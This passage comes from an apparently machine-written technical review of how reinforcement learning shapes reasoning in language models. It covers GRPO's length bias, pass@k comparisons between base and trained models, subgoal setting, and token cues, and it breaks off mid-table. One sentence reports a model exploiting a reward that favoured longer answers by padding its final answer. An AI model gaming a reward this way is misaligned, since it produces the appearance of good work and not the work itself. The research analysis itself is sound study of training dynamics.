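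They also suggest that a model may need the behaviours to make good use of longer reasoning, but the design can't establish this stronger claim. Even if a model improves more with a behaviour, it might still be able to develop that behaviour by itself. Mistral-Small-24B hardly verified or backtracked at first, but came to do both often without priming. The ARC-1D models exceeded 90% after priming on examples with no backtracking.

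Llama's failure in the original experiment was probably not due to a complete absence of the behaviour. At 1,024 responses per step, Llama wrote about 256,000 responses over the run, so a behaviour that appeared in one response in a thousand would have turned up about 256 times. Llama was also getting up to 30% of the puzzles right, so training had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. If most of those came from short, direct attempts, training would have made such attempts more common before the rare searches had produced many correct answers.

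The web-search runs give some support to this account. Without priming, the variety of the model's output collapsed quickly and its accuracy soon stopped rising, while the primed model kept exploring for longer. On this view, the starting behaviours matter because they affect which method training settles on early. If so, different problems, more samples per prompt or a reward for variety might have helped Llama without priming, but a longer run of the same kind might not have.

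Priming also leaves the origin of the behaviour uncertain. A thousand examples were enough to make Llama search in a way it almost never had before. That is very little data for teaching a new skill, so it seems more likely that Llama had already learned the parts of the skill from its pretraining text and the examples only made it use them more often.

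## Why responses grow longer and whether length means decomposition

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses to the training questions grew steadily longer on average during training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens on some problems. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this growth as a sign that the model learned to use more "thinking time", which encouraged reflection and the exploration of other solutions. The paper attributes the growth solely to the model's own adaptation, but at least part of it had an outside cause, since average length jumped when DeepSeek raised the response limit.

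Response length is easy to measure, since counting tokens requires no classifier, but it is not a reliable measure of decomposition. A response can also be long because the model tries many dead ends or repeats itself, and stating a subgoal can make a response shorter. Of the two invented Countdown traces that reach 32, the one that tries combinations in turn contains nine calculations, while the one that first sets out to make 8 contains three.

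### How the training objective treats long answers

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the original formula then divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues showed that this division treats long wrong answers gently. In the earlier group of eight responses with three correct, each wrong response had an advantage of −0.77. Suppose one of the wrong responses has 500 tokens and another has 2,000:

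> 500 tokens: −0.77 ÷ 500 = −0.00154 per token
>
> 2,000 tokens: −0.77 ÷ 2,000 = −0.000385 per token

Each token in the longer response gets a quarter of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. For correct responses, dividing by length favours short answers. With an advantage of +1.29, each token gets about +0.0026 in a 500-token response but only about +0.0006 in a 2,000-token one.

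The effect is easiest to see when a response can no longer reach the right answer. The model can give its wrong answer now, at 500 tokens, or continue and give it at 2,000. Without the division, both choices get −0.77, so training favours neither. With the division, the shorter response gets four times the penalty per token, so the model becomes more likely to continue. Once a response has reached the right answer, the division favours stopping. Over many updates, wrong responses should become longer and correct ones shorter.

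To remove this bias, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition-style mathematics problems with each method, rewarding only correctness. Responses in both runs at first grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO their growth slowed. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong responses and was no less accurate.

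So the bias in the objective seems to explain much of the late growth in this model, but not the early growth, which happened without it. However, the comparison also changes whether the objective divides by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, which could also affect length.

The bias can also make a model appear to have learned to reason at length. Liu and colleagues further pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, then applied GRPO and Dr. GRPO separately. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, the pattern people associate with the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO improved accuracy with much less growth in length.

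Length growth under PPO, the older algorithm, doesn't necessarily provide independent confirmation either. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they examined. PPO can also limit length, because it usually penalizes the model for each token that departs from a reference model. If every token departs equally, a response of 2,000 tokens receives four times the penalty of one with 500. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this penalty may stop responses from growing. GRPO puts the corresponding penalty directly into the loss instead of adding it up as part of the reward.

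It is uncertain how much the length bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, but it may simplify what the code does. Some conclusions drawn from biased runs seem to hold when the bias is removed. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, and found the same pattern in performance under the biased and unbiased methods.

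### Longer answers to problems already solved

Responses also grow longer on problems that provide no learning signal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, collected problems that a model already answered correctly in every sample at the start of training, so every advantage on them is zero. The average response to these problems still became longer during training, including on test problems the model never trained on.

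The cause must therefore lie in what the model learned from other problems. A model uses the same weights for easy and hard questions, so a habit that helps with one kind can spread to the other. Wu and colleagues tracked words such as "however" and "wait", which often come before a new stretch of reasoning. These words became more common both on problems the model always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time, and the increase was larger on the hard ones. They conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check from hard problems, then does so even when it doesn't need to.

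This explanation is plausible, but the word counts support it only weakly, because they would rise in longer responses even if the model hesitated no more often per thousand tokens. Wu and colleagues also describe training with the version of GRPO that divides by length, so some of the habit that spread to easy problems could have come from that bias rather than from useful checking on hard ones. They saw the same growth when they trained the same base model by supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward for correctness, so longer answers to easy problems are not specific to reinforcement learning.

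They next tested how much of this length the models needed. Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, acts only on groups in which every response is correct. It truncates any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, as long as the cut removes at least 32 tokens. The program then rescores the shortened response, which counts as wrong if the cut removed the answer. The method changes only about 0.5% of responses. The table shows AIME 2024 results for three models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

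| Model size | Before | After, 4,000-token training limit | After, 8,000-token training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
| 7 billion | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
| 32 billion | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

With the higher limit, all three models became more accurate while using less than half as many tokens. The truncation rule doesn't explain all of these changes, because the training limits were far below the models' usual response lengths and reinforcement learning raises accuracy anyway. Another version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 57.6% with 9,983 tokens. But the results show that most of the text these models had been writing was unnecessary.

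### When extra length does useful work

Some of the length did matter. Under the lower limit in the table, 4,000 tokens, the largest model lost 7 percentage points on AIME 2024 but nothing on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems. The harder competition problems apparently needed longer responses.

A response limit acts as a length penalty, because a response that hits the limit before giving an answer earns nothing. Raising the limit lets longer attempts earn a reward. When DeepSeek did this, R1-Zero's accuracy rose too, so at least some of the additional text was probably useful. But this doesn't show how the model used the extra length. It could have solved more parts of each problem, tried more approaches, or checked its results more often.

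Length also rises with the variety of strategies a model uses, as the study behind HICRA found, and, up to a point, with the difficulty of the problem. In *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) sampled ten responses per problem from several reasoning models and grouped the problems by how often each model solved them. Responses grew longer as problems got harder, but were shorter again for problems the model never solved. Xia and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they didn't measure confidence. A problem with an obvious but wrong solution would also produce short wrong answers.

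A model that stops early on its hardest problems is not dividing them into more parts, or at least is not writing more parts down. Training on problems that are too hard can also lengthen responses without improving them, as it did for Mistral-7B in experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

### Why the longer of two responses is more often wrong

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Re²* that longer responses were less accurate, both overall and within individual problems. They drew 128 responses to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, and from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model trained extensively with reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. If length measured how thoroughly a model had reasoned, its longer responses to the same problem should have been right more often.

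Wang and colleagues read some of the long responses and traced their length to early mistakes, such as choosing the wrong method or overanalysing the assumptions. They tested this by cutting wrong responses short and letting the model continue from the cut. For most of the wrong responses, keeping just the first 20% made the model substantially less likely to succeed than if it started afresh, and although it wrote more after a bad start, it seldom recovered.

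This can be true even if the ability to write longer responses makes a model better. For example, a model might make one attempt at a puzzle, use 500 tokens, and succeed three times in ten. Training then teaches it to check the result and try again if the first attempt failed. The second attempt also takes 500 tokens and succeeds in two of the seven remaining cases.

| | Responses | Correct | Length |
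|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 3 | 500 tokens |
| After training, first attempt succeeds | 3 | 3 | 500 tokens |
| After training, second attempt needed | 7 | 2 | 1,000 tokens |

Training has raised accuracy from 30% to 50% and average length from 500 to 850 tokens. The trained model's short responses are all correct, but only 29% of its long ones are. Long responses are correct less often because the model writes them only after it has difficulty with a problem. Forcing the model to stop at 500 tokens would bring its accuracy back to 30%.

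The same example shows how training can favour a second attempt even though long responses are usually wrong. After a failed first attempt, stopping guarantees a wrong answer, while continuing succeeds two times in seven. Continuing at that point therefore earns more reward on average, so training makes it more likely. Training also makes the first attempt more reliable, which reduces the number of second attempts. Average length can rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger.

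Extra length is more likely to help if the model uses it to abandon a bad start. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose between giving an answer and starting again. The reward for starting again was the estimated chance of success from scratch. The share of responses that started again rose from 0.5% to more than 30%, and accuracy improved more than under DAPO with the same number of generated tokens. Starting again is a deliberate form of backtracking, but it needed a reward designed for it, so the result doesn't show that rewarding only final answers would have increased it as much.

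Other experiments suggest that responses can also be too short. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on school-level and competition mathematics. On questions that a model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when responses were near or slightly below the average length of that question's correct responses, and fell when they were much shorter or much longer. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions.

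The way He and colleagues measured length may have contributed to this peak. They expressed each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question. Correct responses cluster around their own average, so if wrong ones vary more in length, accuracy will peak there whatever the cause. Questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves also leave little room for accuracy to vary. Xia and colleagues measured length more directly. They grouped 200 answers per question from a version of Qwen3-14B by length and also found that accuracy rose and then fell as answers got longer. Both teams observed lengths rather than setting them, so neither showed that asking for a response of the best length would produce the best accuracy.

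### Comparing behaviour at a given length

Two traces of the same length can contain very different amounts of backtracking or planning. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares three versions of a small reasoning model on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. The starting version averaged 7,148 tokens and 24.2 backtracks per trace. After reinforcement learning, these averages barely changed, to 7,136 tokens and 23.9 backtracks, but the model backtracked relatively more on problems it could solve. The supervised fine-tuned version wrote longer traces but averaged only 14.4 backtracks per trace.

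Measuring only average length would have hidden the change from reinforcement learning and misrepresented the effect of fine-tuning. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned model was imitating the wordiness of its examples. They counted backtracking rather than subgoals, so subgoal setting could have changed differently. In Apriel-Reasoner, subgoals became more common as traces became shorter.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, looked inside the models instead of at the text. As a model writes, its internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Over a whole response, these points form a path. They measured how direct the path is:

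> directness = straight-line distance from the first point to the last ÷ total distance travelled

A perfectly straight path scores 1, and longer paths tend to score lower because of their length alone. In a random walk, for instance, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a walk with four times as many steps scores about half as high. Models write more on harder problems, so their paths would look less direct there even if nothing else changed.

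To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues predicted directness from length alone and kept the part that length couldn't explain. They measured how that part varied with problem difficulty, which they estimated from the success rates of 32 models. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts on 500 problems in each of three fields. One field was Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver must decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. The table gives the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

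| Field | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

For reasoning models on programming problems, the correlation was −0.73 before correcting for length. After the correction, harder problems went with more direct paths, a pattern that ordinary models did not show. So on programming problems, reasoning models do seem to do something other than run the same process for longer. The difference is much smaller in mathematics, the subject of most experiments on subgoals, and nearly disappears in Boolean satisfiability.

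These results concern reasoning training in general more than reinforcement learning. Five of the six reasoning models learned by imitating traces from other models. Only QwQ-32B had undergone reinforcement learning, and that came after supervised fine-tuning.

A direct path also does not show that a model has decomposed the problem. To connect the paths with behaviour, Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label each sentence of the programming traces, with subgoal decomposition as one of six labels. The pattern was most closely associated with changing strategy and expressing uncertainty, especially in the four models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and with verification in Phi-4-Reasoning. The researchers' estimates for individual behaviours leave out subgoal decomposition, so a link with subgoals is possible but untested. For the other behaviours, the labels and the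 paths come from the same responses, so the analysis cannot show whether one causes the other.

One smaller test did involve subgoals. The researchers looked for a direction in the internal states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B associated with each behaviour, then translated it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Only the direction for subgoal decomposition had a notable positive correlation with the same behaviour in that model, and the correlation was just 0.16. The direction also tracked problem difficulty, so it may have reflected harder problems rather than subgoals.

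### What happens to subgoals when training penalizes length

Many developers now add a length penalty to reduce the cost of responses. If longer responses contained more subgoals only because they contained more of everything, a penalty should also reduce the number of subgoals. *AALC* (2025) reports such a reduction in two models trained with a reward that balances accuracy against length, one based on Qwen2.5-Math and the other on a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o labelled subgoal setting, verification, backtracking and enumeration in their answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Subgoal setting and verification were the most common, and all four became less frequent as responses became shorter.

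The researchers conclude that their method mainly removes redundant reasoning. But if a response half as long contains half as many subgoals, the number of subgoals per word is unchanged. Their labelling approach also comes from Zeng and colleagues, who define subgoal setting broadly, so a model that skips easy steps could score lower without setting fewer intermediate targets.

Apriel-Reasoner's training also penalized long responses, yet its subgoals increased. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. If stating a subgoal prevents failed attempts on hard problems but only adds tokens on easy ones, a length penalty should encourage subgoals on hard problems and discourage them on easy ones. Apriel-Reasoner's figures do come from the harder AIME problems, but the two studies also used different models, penalties and definitions.

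A crude length penalty can also damage a model's reasoning. He and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to length from the reward for every response, right or wrong. Qwen3-4B's responses at first became shorter with no loss of correctness, but later in training they grew longer again, mainly because the wrong ones did. The researchers suspect that the penalty had weakened the model's ability to carry a solution through to the end.

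GRPO may have made that pressure stronger than it looks. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 1,200, and the penalty is the length divided by 10,000. The rewards are −0.10 and −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A difference of 200 tokens between two wrong answers produces a signal about as strong as the usual difference between a right answer and a wrong one, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers to problems it can't solve.

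Rewarding length didn't produce deeper reasoning either. When He and colleagues added the length term instead of subtracting it, responses grew, but the later growth coincided with more repetition. Other evidence also suggests that extra text has little value in itself. Priming Llama on long placeholder text did not help it on Countdown, and some fixed openings lengthen a base model's responses without making them more accurate.

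Without a length penalty, the growth may occur outside the reasoning. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) separates the thinking part of each response from the final answer. With no penalty, the final answer grew rapidly while the thinking part stayed about the same length, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting a reward that favoured longer responses. With their penalty in place, both parts grew together.

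More selective methods encourage longer or shorter responses depending on the problem. A method from He and colleagues compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of each group of responses, then rewards responses for being shorter or longer, depending on which half was more accurate. This improved accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over GRPO on one mathematics competition. Xia and colleagues encourage longer responses on hard problems and shorter ones on easy problems, which made responses 12% shorter on average than under GRPO and slightly more accurate.

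Wu and colleagues cut off unusually long correct responses. This affected few responses, but the model's choice of whether to write words like "wait" quickly became almost fixed. Those words often begin a new line of work, so the model was becoming somewhat less likely to explore. To slow this change, they had to add a separate penalty on large changes to the most affected tokens.

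## Comparing trained models with many samples from the base model

Some studies compare which problems the base and trained models can solve, rather than their response lengths or labelled behaviours. These studies give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training may only have made rare successes common.

Small success rates add up quickly over many attempts. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 64 is:

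> pass@64 = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^64 ≈ 0.73

The base model solves this problem on 2% of single tries, which gives it a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Training that raised the single-try success rate from 2% to 73% would look like a huge improvement, even though it would only match what the base model could do with 64 tries.

### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows a model's true success rate, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k responses and noting whether any is correct gives a very noisy estimate. The standard method draws a larger number, n, and counts the correct ones, c:

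> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong responses. If three of eight responses are correct and k is 2, 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain only wrong responses, so pass@2 is 18/28, or 64%. Putting the observed rate of 3/8 into the simpler formula would give 61%, and that shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. Researchers average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

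The advantage of this method disappears when k equals n, because the problem then counts as solved if any of the n responses succeeds. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 1,024 attempts. Published curves often end at k = n, so they are noisiest at the large values of k that the argument depends on.

### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison across many models. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with the versions of these models that Zeng and colleagues had trained with GRPO. They drew 128 or 1,024 responses per problem on GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

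The trained models did better with one attempt. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. Results were similar in programming and in mathematics problems with images, though the starting models there were instruction-tuned or distilled.

The curves can cross because training may raise the success rate on some problems while lowering it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves seven of them in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other three. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 56%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 70%.

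Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition questions. The table shows results in percent for the base model and for the model after 150 and 450 steps of GRPO.

| Problems | pass@1: base → 150 → 450 | pass@256: base → 150 → 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9 → 26.1 → 42.5 | 67.2 → 66.3 → 64.3 |
| Omni-MATH, new problems | 10.2 → 25.1 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 68.3 → 63.9 |
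| MATH500 | 34.5 → 74.4 → 76.3 | 96.2 → 97.2 → 95.4 |

Most of the loss at 256 attempts came late in training, when accuracy on new problems was improving slowly. On MATH500, however, the models trained with each of six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, scored at least as high as the base model at 256 attempts.

The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models could solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed.

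Yue and colleagues go further and argue that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. They support this with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as its own more typical responses.

Because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, it can hide the decisions that matter most. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to one token in a 1,000-token response, perhaps a token that begins an unusual subgoal. That token raises the perplexity of the whole response by less than 1% compared with a token the model was certain of. A response with low perplexity therefore mostly resembles what the base model writes, but the base model may still be unlikely to choose the same approach.

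The test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, stayed well above its base model at every k. So the RL-trained models did not lose their lead just because the base model had enough attempts to solve everything.

### Correct answers from incorrect reasoning

A base model can also catch up through lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, and a model that favours small or round numbers could do much better on some problems and worse on others.

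Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the reasoning. On GSM8K, they looked at the hardest problems each model had solved, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had a sound solution to five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six.

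For the AIME check, the researchers removed 12 of the 30 problems as easy to guess. The pass@k curves looked similar on the remaining 18, which is useful evidence that guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern, but such a small sample offers only limited reassurance.

Judging whether a solution is sound is also harder than it seems. Yue and colleagues include a response from Qwen2.5-7B to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. It gives the right answer, 73, but only because two mistakes cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then in effect subtracts 805 instead of 905. A strict reader would reject this solution, but a lenient one might accept it because the method is right.

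Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to remove lucky guesses on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but counts a response as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times.

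A later study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up when only the final answer had to be correct, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 with any number of samples per problem up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized its solutions.

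The two models were closer together on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model had no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from the training problems. They may be right, but the best evidence for an expansion still comes from two sets of 30 problems.

The judge's mistakes could also favour the trained model. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects half of all sound solutions. A problem with one sound solution among 1,024 responses would have a 50% chance of counting as unsolved, while a problem with 100 would almost certainly count as solved. The base model has more problems with only a few successes, so false rejections lower its score more. Wen and colleagues checked for this by reading cases where a model had a few correct answers but the judge accepted none of the reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections.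 They still list their reliance on a model to judge the reasoning as a key limitation.

They also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve the reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, GRPO on average reinforces it, as it does any feature more common among correct responses. This effect stops once every response to a problem has the right answer. In their training run, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers to a typical fully learned problem.

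### Whether longer training changes the result

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs were too short. ProRL, a training recipe from NVIDIA researchers, uses a much longer run and several measures to keep the model exploring. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the claim behind ProRL is that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting model. Wen and colleagues say ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of problem and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. The developers reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

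In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues compared two ProRL models with the starting model, question by question. Four of the researchers had also helped develop ProRL. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the starting model did, allowing thousands of attempts on most questions. The second ProRL model gained 48 questions, only 9 of them in mathematics, and lost 175.

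Some of these changes must be due to chance, since two sets of samples from the same model would also solve slightly different questions. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain a ratio of nearly four to one.

ProRL's results support both sides, depending on the task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the base and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024. On three other tasks, including ARC-1D and another form of graph colouring, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

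These three tasks are the best candidates for something beyond amplification. They don't show what a true base model could have learned, though, because ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

### Gains that the average hides

A trained model can solve new problems even when its average pass@k falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number changed from solvable to unsolvable.

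They argue that ordinary training will inevitably do badly on this measure. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More practice on that problem can raise accuracy but can't raise pass@256, and it may narrow the range of approaches the model tries on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

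The argument is slightly too strong, because one success in eight attempts can be luck. A problem that the model solves 0.5% of the time will have at least one success in about 4% of groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But an experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the general point. When they updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but they give wrong answers a reward of −1, which can presumably still push the model away from approaches that fail.

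Pass@k sometimes rises during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K through a training run. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge it needed. The starting pass@256 suggests this is true for most of the problems, but the increase is evidence against it, because it comes from problems that the earlier model failed to solve in 256 attempts.

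### Why available solutions are not enough

The original model solved all 29 word problems in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* within 64 attempts, which shows how easily a small test can make old abilities look new. When the researchers sampled the model's responses instead of always taking its most likely next token, it solved the problems 23.5% of the time on average, and its pass@8 was already 78%. Because the model often got these problems right, the result is weak evidence about problems it almost never solves.

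The researchers also examined what training had changed inside a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The features that training strengthened most were active on arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps.

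Adding these features to the original model's internal state raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% it reached through reinforcement learning. These scores counted only correct answers in the required format. When the researchers ignored format, the original model scored 27.5%, and adding the features raised this only to 33.3%, with wide margins of error. Much of the apparent improvement from this short training run therefore came from putting answers in a form the grading program could read.

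A different set of features seemed to matter for the arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. But strengthening them in the original model raised its accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. These features stayed active throughout a response in the trained model but faded in the original model.

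So a model may sometimes reach the right answer even if no simple change makes it do so reliably. Training may have taught it to keep a useful process going, not just to choose among finished solutions. But the experiment tried only a few ways of adding the features, and a more flexible method might have recovered more of the gain.

### Predicting what training will improve

If training mostly builds on rare successes, pass@k before training should predict which models will improve. Qu tested this on the string-editing task, in which a model has to combine two operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. A program checked every intermediate result, which practically ruled out lucky guesses and meant that the reward covered the steps as well as the final answer.

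Qu prepared six versions of each of three small models by varying how many examples they saw of the two operations separately and combined. Nine of the 18 versions solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved with training. Of the nine that solved none, only one improved, the version of Gemma-3-1B that had a few successes on its training problems.

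Testing the operations separately was less useful. If Qu had predicted improvement only for the versions that could do both operations in isolation, the prediction would have been right in 13 cases. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that testing separate skills adds anything to pass@k.

The gain at large k also depended on the starting model. One version of Qwen3-1.7B already had a pass@64 of 89%, and training mainly raised its accuracy, from 75% to 99%. Another version started with 6% accuracy and a pass@64 of 18%, which rose to 45% and 48%. The same training method can therefore look like amplification in one model while expanding what another can solve within 64 attempts.

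### What pass@k shows about subgoals

None of these comparisons measures subgoal setting. Suppose a base model solves a Countdown puzzle in 20 of 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves it in 700, and 420 of the trained model's successes state a subgoal. If 12 of the base model's successes also state one, the rate among successes is 60% for both models, and training could have made subgoals more common just by making successful responses more common. If none of the base model's successes state one, the trained model has found another way to solve the puzzle. Pass@k would be the same in both cases.

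To tell them apart, researchers would have to label the base model's successful traces and compare them with the trained model's successes on the same problems. Labeling the unsuccessful traces too would show whether subgoals were associated with success before training. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* comes close to this design by separating correct from incorrect attempts, but it counts backtracking rather than subgoals, and its starting model could already reason at length.

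Yue and colleagues provide a little of the missing evidence. In the response about the town's residents, the base model sets one subgoal when it writes that it first needs to find how many people own at least one item, and a second when it later writes that it needs to find another quantity, Y. It also rejects a negative number of residents as impossible and tries another approach. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that such behaviours were already common in Qwen-2.5-7B. But Yue and colleagues picked this response by hand from 2,048, so it can't show how often the model's successful responses contain subgoals.

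Qu proposes a test that could show whether a model fails because it doesn't choose a good subgoal. Researchers would give the base model the beginning of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. For the puzzle with the target 32, they could supply only the line "I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3". If the success rate rose from 2% to 50%, the model could already carry out most of the solution and had mainly lacked a good subgoal. If the rate stayed near 2%, the model's difficulty would be in making 8 or in using it to reach 32.

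## Drawing the behaviour out of a base model without training it

Qu's proposed test would give a base model a useful first line and let it write the rest. In October 2026, two groups published experiments that give the model much less, sometimes just one word that contains no information about the problem. If a base model then reasons as well as it would after reinforcement learning, the training was not needed to create the ability.

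### Finding an opening that works

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang and colleagues start from the observation that half of Olmo-3-7B's correct responses to MATH-500 began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. The full stop only completes the last sentence of the prompt. After the blank line, the model nearly always wrote "Okay".

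To find out whether such openings cause better answers, the researchers began each response with a *token cue*, a fixed opening of one or two tokens, and let the model continue with its weights unchanged. For each model and prompt, they listed the model's 20 most likely openings on 30 training problems. They then drew 16 responses per problem after each opening and picked the opening whose final answers agreed most, as measured by the lowest average entropy. This search needed no answer key. When they later tried 500 openings for Olmo on MATH-500, the chosen one scored about 1 percentage point below the best.

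The search selected the full stop, the blank line and "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, and "Alright" and a comma for Qwen3-14B. The table compares the models' single-attempt accuracy with that of versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

| Model and test | Base model | With the cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
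| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
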